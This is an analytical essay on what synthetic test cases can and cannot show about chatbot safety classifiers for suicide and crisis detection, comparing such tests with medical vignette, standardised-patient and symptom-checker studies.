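# When synthetic test cases can and cannot validate a safety classifier

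## Safety classifiers, synthetic test cases and the claims a test can support

A safety classifier is a program that labels a message or a conversation as dangerous or not. Companies that run chatbots use them to detect a user who may be suicidal, or a request for help with something harmful, so that the product can show a helpline number, withhold an answer or pass the conversation to a person. Developers need to test a classifier before they rely on it, often with synthetic cases, which are inputs that a clinician, a template or a language model produced for the test. Whether a good score on these cases is evidence of how the classifier will perform with real users depends largely on what developers want to conclude from it.

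### What a classifier takes in and puts out

OpenAI's free moderation model is a typical classifier. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it accepts text and images and returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each of thirteen categories. Three of the categories cover self-harm: content that promotes or depicts it, a speaker's expressed intention to do it, and instructions for it. In an example from OpenAI's *Moderation* guide for developers, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and about 0.001 for self-harm, and the model flags only the violence. A developer can run the model on the user's message, the chatbot's reply, or both. A reply that refuses a harmful request can set off a flag because it discusses the harmful thing. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals rather than automatic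 decisions to block.

The input can also be longer than one message. A request that looks ordinary alone may mean something else after earlier signs of distress, sometimes in a separate conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short-lived notes that carry such context forward. A test made of single messages does not cover this kind of risk.

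Products respond differently when a classifier flags a conversation. On Claude.ai, Anthropic runs a small model that scans active conversations and shows a banner with helplines when it detects possible suicidal thoughts, or fiction centred on suicide. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature in which automated monitoring flags a conversation and trained staff review it. If they also see a serious concern, the company notifies a friend or relative whom the user nominated in advance. A false alarm on Claude.ai therefore shows the user an unneeded banner, while one in Trusted Contact leads a reviewer to read a private conversation. In both products, a user whose case is missed does not get this layer of help.

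The classifier is separate from the chatbot it monitors. Many published tests in this field grade the chatbot's replies, which doesn't show how well the classifier works. A chatbot can respond well to a suicidal user when the classifier misses the danger, or respond badly when the classifier detects it.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Someone has to choose a threshold to turn a score into a label. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous cases but raises more false alarms. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this trade-off with a prostate cancer test that divides the blood level of a protein by the volume of the prostate. At a threshold of 0.05, the test caught 99.6% of the men with significant cancer but correctly cleared only 3% of the men without it. Raising the threshold on the same test changed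 these figures to 98% and 16% at 0.08, and to 72% and 57% at 0.15.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a paper on classifiers that guard language models, chooses the threshold in two ways. One takes the threshold with the highest sum of the two success rates. The other takes the lowest score among all known harmful examples, so the classifier misses none of them, though it may still miss others. If a developer sets the threshold on synthetic cases, it may be wrong for real ones.

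The standard measures are all calculated from a two-by-two table. The counts here come from *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025), which tested a crisis filter on 1,800 messages. The columns divide the messages by reference label, the answer the test treats as correct. In this study, the reference label was the verdict of two clinicians.

| | Crisis | Not a crisis | Total |
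|---|---|---|---|
| Filter flagged it | 891 | 7 | 898 |
| Filter did not flag it | 9 | 893 | 902 |
| Total | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that the classifier flags, here 891 of 900 (99.0%). Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag, here 893 of 900 (99.2%). Prevalence is the share of all cases that are dangerous, which the researchers set at exactly half. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are actually dangerous, here 891 of 898 (99.2%). This figure matters most to someone who has to act on the flags, and it falls as dangerous cases become rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

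### Kinds of synthetic case, and why people use them

A vignette is a short description of a patient or situation, usually written by a clinician, that gives details such as age, symptoms and what the person has said so far. Templates take less work, because a person writes a sentence with a gap in it and a program fills the gap from a list. OpenAI made training data for its moderation model this way, using sentences that call someone or something selfish or foolish. The sentence is hateful if the gap is filled with a demographic group and safe if it is filled with a random object, such as a black blanket. The same method can produce matched pairs of test cases.

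A language model can also write the messages outright, as in the set of 1,800 above. Simulated conversations add further turns. Sometimes people write these conversations, and sometimes a language model plays the user. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the prompts for *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots support people in crisis, and were told not to reproduce identifiable details from real cases. For VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, clinicians wrote ten user profiles, each with one of four risk levels, from none to immediate, and a set degree of openness about that risk. A model then acted out the profiles in chats of at most 20 turns or 4,000 words, as *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports. It is unclear how lifelike such users are. *VERA-MH* (2026) points out that there is no settled standard to compare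 them with, because the transcripts that clinicians know best come from talk therapy, and people are usually much more direct with a chatbot.

Rewritten real text stays closest to actual use because the tester starts from something that happened and changes it enough to protect the person. OpenAI comes close to this with a set of long conversations that its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes as based on real-world scenarios. In one of its chatbot tests, Anthropic uses real conversations instead of synthetic users and has a newer model continue them from the middle. Those conversations come only from users who chose to share them through a feedback button.

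Inventing test cases protects privacy, since few people would want a stranger to read their most distressing conversations. The rarity of real cases is at least as important a reason. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, a researcher reading messages at random would need to read about 1.8 million to find 900. Hardly anyone would pay clinicians to label that many, though two clinicians can label 1,800. Searching with a classifier would be cheaper, but it would leave out the cases the classifier misses, which testers need most.

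Public test collections contain few queries about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) examined existing health benchmarks and found suicidal thoughts in 73 queries, 0.39% of the total, and self-harm in 36. Only 9 of the 73 were in the conversational benchmarks, which resemble how people use a chatbot.

Synthetic cases also come with a known answer. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a privacy study, describes this as an advantage of synthetic data, since the researcher controls the setting and has access to the ground truth. If a clinician's profile of a user is marked "high risk", nobody has to guess the user's state afterwards. But the label records what the profile's author intended, and the text a model then produces may not convey it.

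Finally, testers can make synthetic cases as hard as they like. OpenAI selects examples that are likely to draw out bad responses, and warns that the resulting "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". A score on synthetic cases can therefore understate a classifier's performance in use as well as overstate it.

### A typical validation: the 2025 behavioural-health filter

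The study by Nelson and colleagues is a good example because it is more careful than many. Eight of its nine authors were employees and shareholders of Verily Life Sciences, the company that made the filter. The filter is a large language model with detailed instructions. It first decides whether a message shows a crisis, then identifies which type.

Language models wrote all 1,800 messages. Of these, 900 were crisis messages, with 100 each on abuse, neglect, eating-disorder behaviour, psychosis, self-harm, suicide, substance misuse, violence towards others, and mixtures of these. The other 900 covered topics such as appointments, insurance, test results and diet. The median message was 12 words long. To imitate how people type, more than half contained spelling or grammar errors, and nearly half used texting shorthand. Two licensed clinicians independently labelled every message, with a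 Cohen's kappa of 0.99 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, on which 1 is perfect).

The clinicians probably agreed that closely mainly because the messages were easy to classify. Of the crisis messages, 91.1% stated the risk outright, as in "I want to kill myself", and most of the harmless messages were clearly harmless. The other 8.9% of crisis messages, about 80, were ambiguous. The filter missed nine crisis messages. If all nine were ambiguous, its sensitivity on ambiguous messages would be about 89%, even though its overall sensitivity was 99%.

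The researchers ran two general-purpose classifiers, OpenAI's moderation model and an NVIDIA guardrail, on the same messages. They then repeated the comparison on a second dataset of 794 messages about suicide and self-harm from NVIDIA's AEGIS 2.0 collection. Half of the messages in this second dataset involved a crisis.

| Classifier | Sensitivity, simulated set | Specificity, simulated set | Sensitivity, second set | Specificity, second set |
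|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily filter | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.859 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.419 | 0.999 | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| NVIDIA guardrail | 0.759 | 0.756 | 0.907 | 0.886 |

The Verily filter kept its sensitivity on the second set, which is evidence in its favour, but its false alarms rose from 7 in 900 harmless messages (under 1%) to 56 in 397 (about 14%). The abstract calls the performance "robust, generalizable". That description is reasonably fair for missed cases, but it is hard to see how it applies to false alarms.

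The results for OpenAI's model differed even more between the two sets. It caught 42% of crises in the simulated messages and 88% in the second set. The low figure is largely due to the model having no category for neglect or psychosis. It caught 10% and 21% of those messages, respectively, and the authors expected such gaps. A fairer comparison uses the suicide messages alone, of which it caught 67.5%, against 94.4% for Verily's filter. That is still well below the 88% it caught in the second set.

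The second set also has problems. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) says that its potentially harmful prompts came from real-world interactions, but the sources it names are collections that researchers assembled to train, attack or test chatbots, not records of people seeking help. Two clinicians on the Verily study reviewed the 794 existing labels and reversed 55. NVIDIA had also trained its guardrail on messages from the AEGIS2.0 collection, and Nelson and colleagues list this overlap as a possible source of bias. They add that every message was in English and stood alone, and that "all messages were simulated, not real user messages". They call for validation on patient data before any health service deploys the filter.

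### Four claims

Whether this was a good test depends on the claim it is used to support. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) adopts a principle from educational and psychological measurement: validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) builds a framework for AI evaluation on the same principle. *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford HAI guide for policymakers that draws on that paper, reduces the principle to three questions: what is being claimed, what was tested, and what evidence connects the two. For a safety classifier, it is useful to distinguish four claims: that it fails on a given input, that it handles a named pattern, that it beats another classifier, and that it misses a given share of dangerous cases in real use.

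A single test case can show that a classifier fails on a given input, provided the label is right. Verily's filter missed nine messages that two clinicians called crises, and that finding holds no matter who wrote the messages. It applies to the version and threshold tested.

To show that a classifier handles a named pattern, such as slang for suicide ("unalive") or a threat that emerges over several turns, a tester needs many varied examples and a reason to think they cover the ways real people produce the pattern. Reynolds explains the difficulty with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which the same observations always fit more than one generalisation. The 891 correct flags fit "this filter detects mental-health crises" and "this filter detects explicit statements of risk in short English messages" equally well. The two descriptions imply the same results for nearly every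 message in the test, but different results for a long, evasive message from a real person. More messages from the same generator would do little to show which description is right.

Even a comparison between two classifiers on the same synthetic inputs may mislead, because oddities in the inputs may affect one classifier more than the other. Verily's lead over OpenAI's model in sensitivity was 57 percentage points on the simulated messages and 10 on the second set. In specificity, Verily's filter was far ahead of NVIDIA's guardrail on the simulated messages and slightly behind it on the second set, though the differences there were not statistically significant. Verily's filter did rank first in sensitivity on both sets, which could be useful to a buyer who cares mainly about missed crises.

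A regulator or a worried parent would most like to know what share of danger a classifier misses in real use. That claim requires the strongest evidence, because the test cases must represent the population the classifier will meet. *Copewell* (2026), which describes a system for mental-wellness support, reports that its crisis detector caught 30 of 30 test scenarios. The developers chose the scenarios to cover kinds of expression rather than sampling real crises at random, and the 30 appear to include some exaggerated frustration, which the developers added to test for false alarms. Even if the detector had caught all 30 crises in a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 10%, by the usual rule that the 95% upper bound is three divided by the number of cases.

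Even if the filter catches 99% of simulated crises and clinicians find the simulations realistic, these findings together do not show how often the filter misses real crises. Reynolds argues that two sound inferences may not form a sound chain, because the conclusion of one may not be the premise of the next. A clinician's judgement that a message is plausible is not evidence of how often real users write that way, or of what they write instead. To measure the miss rate, someone has to examine real traffic, as *Beyond Simulations* (2026) did with 20,000 conversations from a mental-health chatbot.

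## Do written cases predict how doctors treat patients?

Health researchers ran into this problem long before anyone tested a classifier. They wanted to know how well doctors treat patients, but doctors behave differently when they know someone is watching, and medical records leave things out. Doctors also see different patients, so a clinic's poor results may only mean that its patients are sicker. A vignette, or written case, is an inexpensive way to avoid these problems because every doctor can get the same case and say what they would do. However, a doctor may do something else in the clinic.

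To find out, researchers needed the same doctors to see the same case in person without knowing it was a test. They used standardised patients, who are trained actors that visit a clinic unannounced, present a scripted illness and afterwards record what the doctor asked, examined and prescribed. The main advantage, as Kwan, Daniels and colleagues (2019) explain in *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, is that the researchers chose the illness and so know the right treatment. With a real patient, they would have to trust the doctor's diagnosis, which may be wrong. Doctors rarely recognise the actors. In the tuberculosis studies described below, they suspected or detected about one in twenty.

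### Close agreement in American clinics

The best-known results in favour of vignettes come from a group led by the physician John Peabody. For *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000), the group randomly selected 20 doctors from two American veterans' hospitals. Each doctor was given eight cases covering four common conditions, both as vignettes and with actors playing the patients. The researchers scored doctors by the share of recommended steps they completed, using a list based on national guidelines and advice from local experts. They also scored the medical records the doctors wrote after the actors' visits.

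*Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes* (Peabody, Luck and colleagues, 2004) repeated the comparison with 116 doctors at four sites, two of them private. Some doctors saw actors playing patients, some completed vignettes and some did both. According to UCSF's *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004), the cases covered lung disease, diabetes, vascular disease and depression, each in a simple version and one with a second diagnosis. The vignettes ran on a computer and took doctors through a visit in the normal order, from history to treatment.

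A related study, *An evaluation of Vignettes for predicting variation in the quality* (2004), covered only preventive care, such as vaccines and cancer screening. Its 71 doctors saw 480 actors and completed 480 matching vignettes, and the researchers checked 11 preventive measures.

| Study | Doctors | Standardised patients | Vignettes | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* | 20 | 76% | 71% | 66% |
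| Peabody and colleagues | 116 | 73% | 68% | 63% |
| *An evaluation of Vignettes for predicting variation in the quality* | 71 | 57% | 54% | 46% |

In all three studies, the vignette score was within about five points of the score with actors, and the score from records was further away. In the two general studies, vignettes came closer than records for every condition, for both simple and complex cases, and at every level of training. Preventive care ranged from 40% to 67% across clinics, and vignettes predicted that variation about as well as actors did. In *Predicting the Quality of Preventive Care*, an earlier conference report on the same project, Dresselhaus, Luck and colleagues describe fitting their statistical model to half of the data and applying it to the other half, which is a harder test than fitting it to all the data at once.

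Data from real care is not necessarily better than an invented case, because the medical records evidently left out things that doctors did. UCSF also reports a companion study in which records noted a patient's second diagnosis only 27% of the time.

However, overall scores can be close even when scores in some categories are far apart. In the preventive-care study, vignette scores matched or exceeded the actors' scores in three of four categories but were lower overall, so they must have been much lower in the fourth, cancer screening. The results also concern groups of doctors, and the 2000 study recommends vignettes for measuring the care that "a group of physicians" provides. Peabody went further in the UCSF article and called them a very precise way to find an individual doctor's strengths and weaknesses, but a match between two group averages can't establish that.

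### Large gaps in China and India

Sylvia, Xue and colleagues (2017), in *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, got a very different result. They sent actors to 274 health facilities in three provinces to present a textbook case of possible tuberculosis. Each actor complained of a fever and a cough that would not go away. If the doctor asked, the actor added that the cough had lasted two to three weeks and came with night sweats and weight loss. The researchers counted the case as correctly managed if the doctor ordered a chest X-ray or a sputum test, or referred the patient to a higher-level facility. This standard was lenient, since a doctor who also prescribed useless or harmful drugs could still pass.

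Doctors managed 41% of the actors correctly. A few weeks later, the researchers gave the same case as a vignette to 243 of the village and township doctors, leaving out the county hospitals, where doctors had done much better. This group managed 81% of cases correctly on the vignette, compared with about 36% with the actors. They also prescribed fewer antibiotics on the vignette.

The Delhi pilot of this tuberculosis case found an even larger gap. Pai and colleagues (2015), in *Use of standardised patients to assess quality of tuberculosis care*, recruited private practitioners, many of whom practised alternative medicine or had no medical degree. Of the 69 who completed the vignette, 50 (73%) ordered an X-ray or a sputum test on it, but only 7 (10%) had done so for the actor. This was a small convenience sample, but chance cannot plausibly explain a difference this large.

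Researchers call this the know-do gap, because the vignette measures what doctors know and the actor's visit measures what they do. In the American studies, doctors scored slightly lower on vignettes than with actors, which is the reverse of that gap. Sylvia and colleagues' claim that every comparison of vignettes with standardised patients has found such a gap is therefore only loosely true. No fixed correction could turn a vignette score into a score for practice, because the direction of the error changes from one setting to another.

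### The gap depends on what counts as correct

A second Chinese comparison shows how much the choice of outcome matters. *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested village and township clinics in Sichuan on diabetes and angina. Doctors answered the vignettes first and saw the actors a month later, so they had recently practised on the same case. The matched results below cover 94 visits per disease.

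| Outcome | Vignette | Standardised patient |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed diabetes of some kind | 95% | 80% |
| Diagnosed type 2 diabetes specifically | 30% | 4% |
| Gave correct treatment for diabetes | 34% | 34% |
| Gave a harmful drug for diabetes, among those who prescribed any drug | 3% | 38% |
| Diagnosed angina | 17% | 20% |
| Gave correct treatment for angina | 73% | 60% |

For the same doctors and the same case, vignettes appear to predict practice perfectly when judged by the diabetes treatment score alone, but appear close to useless when judged by the harmful-drug score.

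The vignette was also an unreliable guide to how township and village clinics compared in practice. On the vignette, 40% of township doctors identified type 2 diabetes, against 20% of village doctors. With the actors, hardly anyone in either group did, and the township doctors had no advantage. On the easier question of whether the patient had diabetes at all, the township doctors did better on both tests, and their lead was larger with the actors.

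*The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care* (Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues, 2015) studied 340 practitioners in Bihar, one of India's poorest states. Four in five had no medical degree. The practitioners answered vignettes about a two-year-old with diarrhoea and a child with pneumonia. An actor then visited each practitioner, playing the father of a child with one of the two illnesses. For diarrhoea, 72% of practitioners offered oral rehydration salts on the vignette, but only 17% offered them to the father. The share who gave potentially harmful drugs without the salts rose from 21% on the vignette to 72% during the visit.

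Yet under the strict definition of correct treatment, which required the salts and no unnecessary drugs, 3.5% of practitioners gave correct treatment on the vignette and none did in practice. The gap shrinks from 55 points to 3.5 because almost everyone fails both tests. For pneumonia, the practitioners did about equally badly on paper and in person. Two scores may therefore agree closely only because the standard was so strict that almost everyone failed, or so lenient that almost everyone passed.

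This explains much of why the American results look so much better. Peabody's score averaged many small steps, so a doctor who forgot one question on paper and a different one in the clinic would get the same mark for both, whereas the tuberculosis studies scored one important decision. The American doctors also worked in hospitals and large medical centres, while many of the Indian practitioners had no formal training. Doctors in both groups of studies had agreed in advance to visits from unidentified actors, so the studies did not differ in secrecy. The American vignettes were not more lifelike either. They were presented on a computer screen, while in China one researcher played the patient and answered the doctor's questions aloud, which is closer to a consultation.

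A safety classifier also outputs a single decision, whether to flag. In that respect, testing one is more like the tuberculosis studies than like Peabody's.

### Predicting what an individual doctor will do

Most of these studies compare averages, and few test whether the doctors who do well on vignettes also do well with patients. Mohanan and colleagues tested this and found that, for diarrhoea, practitioners with higher knowledge scores on the vignettes asked the actors more of the essential questions. They found no such link for pneumonia. Prescribing harmful drugs is the error one would most want to predict, but the knowledge score did not predict it for either illness.

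A French study did better at predicting individual decisions. *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes* (Rousseau, Rozenberg and Ravaud, 2015) turned the files of women who had bled severely after childbirth into vignettes with several steps. Thirty obstetricians each answered four vignettes, two based on their own past patients and two on colleagues' patients, but the researchers did not tell them this. The obstetricians chose the same final treatment they had actually given in 49 of the 60 vignettes about their own patients (82%), and the same one their colleague had given in 29 of the 60 about colleagues' patients (48%).

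Memory probably doesn't explain the result. At least ten months had passed, the researchers had altered identifying details, and only one obstetrician correctly picked out both of his or her own cases, when about five would have done so by blind guessing. So the answers reflected something about how each doctor practises. But nearly one in five decisions still differed, some of them seriously. In five vignettes the obstetricians tried other treatments before removing the womb, when in the real emergency they had removed it at once. Rousseau and colleagues point out that a vignette can't fully reproduce urgency and stress, and they suspect that some doctors gave the answer they knew the guidelines recommended.

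### Which causes of the gap apply to software

The 45-point gap from rural China is not a good estimate of how much a classifier's performance will drop with real users, because much of that gap comes from things that happen to people. For the same reason, the Peabody results are not good grounds for reassurance. The relevant causes of the gap are those that have a counterpart in software.

**Whoever writes a vignette selects the facts**, and usually includes the ones that matter. This probably explains little of the gap in China, where doctors in both versions of the test heard only the opening complaint and had to ask for everything else. But there is good evidence that selected facts help. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* (Daniels, Kwan and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in Indian cities in which some actors handed the doctor a positive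 laboratory result for tuberculosis and said they did not understand it. Every type of practitioner then ordered more tuberculosis tests. Daniels and colleagues conclude that some practitioners had been failing to recognise the disease.

This cause applies fully to a classifier, and perhaps more strongly than to a doctor, because a classifier has to label whatever text it gets and can't ask a follow-up question. A vignette might mention a previous suicide attempt and a supply of pills in three sentences. A real user might mention the pills once in a long conversation about exams and never mention the attempt.

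**Doctors know the case is a test.** In a study of asthma care in rural China, *Irrational Use of Medicine in the Treatment of Presumptive Asthma*, the doctors knew during the vignette that researchers were evaluating them, and the researchers told them to assume that they had any equipment or drug they needed. People in that position give the answer that makes them look competent. A simple classifier has no such motive, but it can still respond to the style of the text. If test messages are tidier or more explicit than real ones, the classifier may do better on them for that reason alone.

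**Describing an examination takes less effort than doing one.** A doctor can say "I would examine the chest" in two seconds, while an actual examination takes minutes. The practitioners in Bihar spent an average of 1.6 minutes with the father of the child with diarrhoea. This problem doesn't arise with a classifier, because the same version does the same work on a test message as on a real one, unless a company tests one set-up and deploys a cheaper one that, for instance, cuts long conversations short before classifying them. A developer can rule that out by testing the system exactly as it will run.

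**Doctors have no time or money at stake in a written case.** The evidence that time affects treatment is weaker than one might expect. The clinics in Sylvia's study had about one patient waiting, or none, and consultations lasted around 11 minutes. Kwan and colleagues found that doctors in Nairobi asked as many questions on a facility's busy days as on its quiet ones, although doctors in Mumbai managed cases worse in the evening than in the morning. Money can matter a great deal. Kwan and colleagues describe an experiment in China in which actors pretended to have a viral sore throat, which antibiotics do not treat. When the actors said they would buy any medicine elsewhere, so the doctor would not profit from prescribing it, antibiotic prescriptions fell from 85% to 14%.

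Profit does not explain every gap, though. *Common Medication Could Save 500k Children Per Year* (LoJacono, 2024) describes an experiment with more than 2,000 health workers in 253 Indian towns. The researchers varied whether the actors asked for rehydration salts, whether the health worker could profit from the sale, and whether the town had a free supply. They attributed about 42% of the failure to prescribe the salts to a mistaken belief that patients did not want them, 5% to financial incentives, and 6% to shortages.

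Commissions and crowded waiting rooms can affect how doctors treat patients, but a classifier doesn't face these pressures. It applies the same learned assumptions about what users probably mean in tests and in use, so those assumptions don't create a gap by themselves. But the people who work with the classifier do face similar pressures. In a product such as Trusted Contact, where staff review flagged conversations, a reviewer at the end of a long shift may dismiss a case they would catch in a calm test. A manager may also raise the threshold because there are too many flags to read. We should therefore expect something like a know-do gap in how well the whole service catches users in danger, even if the classifier has none.

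### A standardised patient also follows a script

A more basic problem with applying all this evidence to a classifier is that the researchers deliberately kept the patient's words the same and changed the doctor's situation. In the Chinese tuberculosis study, the researcher who read out the vignette and the actor who visited the clinic presented the same complaint and symptoms. If someone transcribed both meetings and gave a classifier only the patient's side, the transcripts would be nearly identical, apart from differences caused by the doctor's questions, and the classifier would label them the same way. The comparison could therefore show no gap for a classifier even when it shows a large one for doctors.

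A classifier has the opposite problem. Its situation hardly changes between the test and real use, but the wording of its inputs does, and studies with actors were not designed to measure the effect of that change. Daniels and colleagues found that differences between individual actors explained at most 13% as much of the variation in testing as the case, the city and the type of practitioner did. This suggests that the actors' age, weight and manner mattered little, but it provides little evidence about wording, because each actor had learned a script.

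Unlike real patients, the actors in these studies followed a script, and their training taught them to describe the illness in a way that would not mislead the doctor. They also typically had at least a secondary education, which many people with tuberculosis lack. As Kwan and colleagues acknowledge, many real patients struggle to explain their symptoms and history clearly, and a doctor may make mistakes for that reason alone. Even the French vignettes, which were based on real patients, gave the obstetricians short, orderly summaries and a list of treatments to choose from.

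## From vignettes to patients' own words and hospital records

The studies with actors kept the patient's words fixed, so tests of software come closer to showing what happens when the words change. Many of these tests are of symptom checkers, websites and apps where people enter their symptoms and get a list of possible conditions, advice on how urgently to seek care, or both. The urgency advice, called triage, resembles the output of a safety classifier because it assigns a level of danger to a description of a person.

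Most evaluations of symptom checkers copy a method from 2015, which *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) describes and criticises. The 2015 study used 45 vignettes from textbooks and other medical sources: 15 emergencies, 15 problems for an ordinary doctor's appointment and 15 that people could treat at home. Two doctors agreed on the right answer for each, and one person typed every case into the apps.

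Comparing vignette studies with studies of real patients tells us little. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten evaluations, eight of which included WebMD's symptom checker. WebMD's checker put the right condition first in 21% to 53% of cases in the five studies that used vignettes, and in 3% to 33% in the three that used real patients or their records. But the real patients had hand problems, arthritis, HIV or hepatitis C, and even a doctor would need tests to diagnose some of these. Results also differed by up to 32 percentage points among the vignette studies alone. Holding most of the test constant and changing one part is more informative.

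### Changing the doctors who set the answers

El-Osta, Webber and colleagues (2022) changed the reference labels in *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes*. Britain's Royal College of General Practitioners wrote 139 vignettes for them, each with up to three possible diagnoses and one of three triage levels: self-care, primary care or urgent care. Six people without medical training then played the patients in 834 simulated consultations on Healthily, a symptom checker whose maker funded the study. Three general practitioners read the vignettes without seeing the College's answers and wrote their own. The researchers merged the two sets of answers into a third, "consolidated" set.

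Healthily's triage advice was right in 43.3% of 556 consultations when judged against the College's answers, and in 61.9% of the same consultations when judged against the consolidated ones.

Part of this rise came from a change in the triage rule. The College had based the triage level on the most likely diagnosis, while the consolidated answers used the most severe one. For a patient who probably has indigestion but could be having a heart attack, the College's rule might lead to a pharmacist and the other rule to an ambulance. Missing answers may also have contributed. The first comparison had 127 consultations without triage advice and the second had only 14, although the app's output had not changed. The researchers seem to have coded missing advice differently. Correct answers rose by only 103, so the difference in coding could account for much of the improvement. Accuracy on the leading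 diagnosis, which did not depend on the triage rule, rose only from 37.4% to 41.2%.

The individual doctors' labels are better evidence that expert answers are unstable. The College classed 32 of the 139 vignettes as urgent. The three GPs, who all had the same text and instructions, classed 45, 38 and 83 as urgent. A classifier that flagged exactly the 38 cases the second GP called urgent would have 100% sensitivity by that GP's labels and at most 46% by the third GP's.

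For the urgent vignettes, kappa was only 0.44, compared with 0.99 for the mostly clear-cut messages in the Verily study. High agreement on clear cases doesn't show that clinicians would agree about borderline ones.

The rate of unsafe advice can depend on how researchers calculate it. By the consolidated answers, 136 consultations needed urgent care, and Healthily recommended something less urgent in 33 of them (24.3%), which corresponds to a classifier's miss rate. El-Osta and colleagues report a total of 28.6% for unsafe advice, which Imperial College repeated in a news article (Stewart, in *Study calls for improved methods of testing AI symptom checkers*). That total adds the 24.3% to the 4.3% of primary-care consultations in which the app recommended self-care, but the two percentages have different denominators. The app's advice was not urgent enough in 48 of all 556 consultations (8.6%).

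El-Osta and colleagues conclude that vignettes are largely unsuitable for benchmarking symptom checkers, because another panel of doctors could change the answers. This objection is too broad, since doctors can also disagree about how to label a real patient's message. A more particular weakness of vignettes is that their writers usually start from a condition and build a story around it, while a doctor or an app starts from the story, which may fit several conditions. Later tests may settle which condition a real patient had, but a vignette has no follow-up that could settle it.

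### Changing the person who describes the case

A vignette may not contain the answers to a symptom checker's questions, so the people who typed in the College's cases had to guess or follow blanket assumptions, such as that the patient did not smoke. In *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers* (2024), Meczner, who worked for Healthily, used 114 of the same vignettes and the same app to measure how much the typist affects the results.

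Three testers first chose the main complaint for each patient. All three used the same wording for only 4 of the 114 vignettes and expressed the same medical idea for only 21. The app gave all three the same leading condition for 36 vignettes. Three other testers had to use a prescribed complaint and reject any symptom that the vignette did not mention. They all got the same leading condition for 73 vignettes, although the app had also been updated in the meantime. Even among these testers, the app's accuracy was 43.9% with one and 57% with another.

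A safety classifier receives the user's text directly, without anyone else entering it. But someone still has to put a situation into words to make a test case, and a real user might word it differently. Testing one message per situation can't show how much the classifier's answer depends on the wording. Strict instructions make testers agree more, but partly by removing variation that real users would bring.

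### Replacing textbook cases with patients' posts

Some vignettes are also poor at telling a good system from a bad one. In *How suitable are clinical vignettes for the evaluation of symptom checker apps?*, Kopka, Feufel and colleagues (2023) reanalysed two well-known studies with methods psychologists use to check exam questions. One of these, the item-total correlation, measures whether the apps that solve a given case tend to do well on the others. Many vignettes had correlations close to zero, and some had negative ones, meaning that better apps tended to do worse on those cases. The apps also tended to give advice on easier cases and none on harder ones, which inflated their accuracy. When the researchers adjusted for difficulty, most apps changed rank.

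The same group then built vignettes from patients' own words. For *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024) collected two weeks of posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask verified doctors medical questions. They drew posts at random and filled quotas so that the mix of symptoms matched what people enter into symptom checkers. They corrected typing errors and standardised units but otherwise left the wording unchanged. Two doctors agreed on a triage level for each of the final 45 posts.

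The researchers compared these posts with the 45 textbook vignettes from 2015. One vignette describes a woman with "worsening dyspnea" and a "100-pack-year history of smoking", where a patient would probably write that she is short of breath and has smoked heavily for decades. Despite this difference in wording, systems did better overall on the posts than on the vignettes.

| Share of cases triaged correctly | Textbook vignettes | Patients' posts |
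|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| 12 symptom checkers | 48.9% | 67.8% |
| 5 language models | 57.8% | 67.6% |
| Language models, emergencies only | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Language models, ordinary appointments only | 88.0% | 95.3% |
| Language models, self-care only | 18.7% | 6.2% |

The language models improved mostly because the mix of cases changed, and wording had little to do with it. They recommended an ordinary appointment for nearly everything, which was the right answer for far more of the posts than of the textbook cases. *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research* (Kopka and Feufel, 2024), a follow-up paper, shows that only two of the 45 posts were emergencies. Given that count, the published scores imply about 30 ordinary appointments and 13 self-care cases, compared with 15 of each in the textbook set. With their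 textbook accuracy at each level, the models would have scored 67.0% on this new mix, almost exactly their actual score.

The same calculation for the symptom checkers gives 52%, well below their actual 67.8%, so the mix explains only a small part of their gain. Patients' descriptions may have been easier for the apps. But the textbook results came from an earlier study, and the apps may have improved between the two. The researchers also counted a post as solved if either of two typists got the right answer, which could have raised the apps' score.

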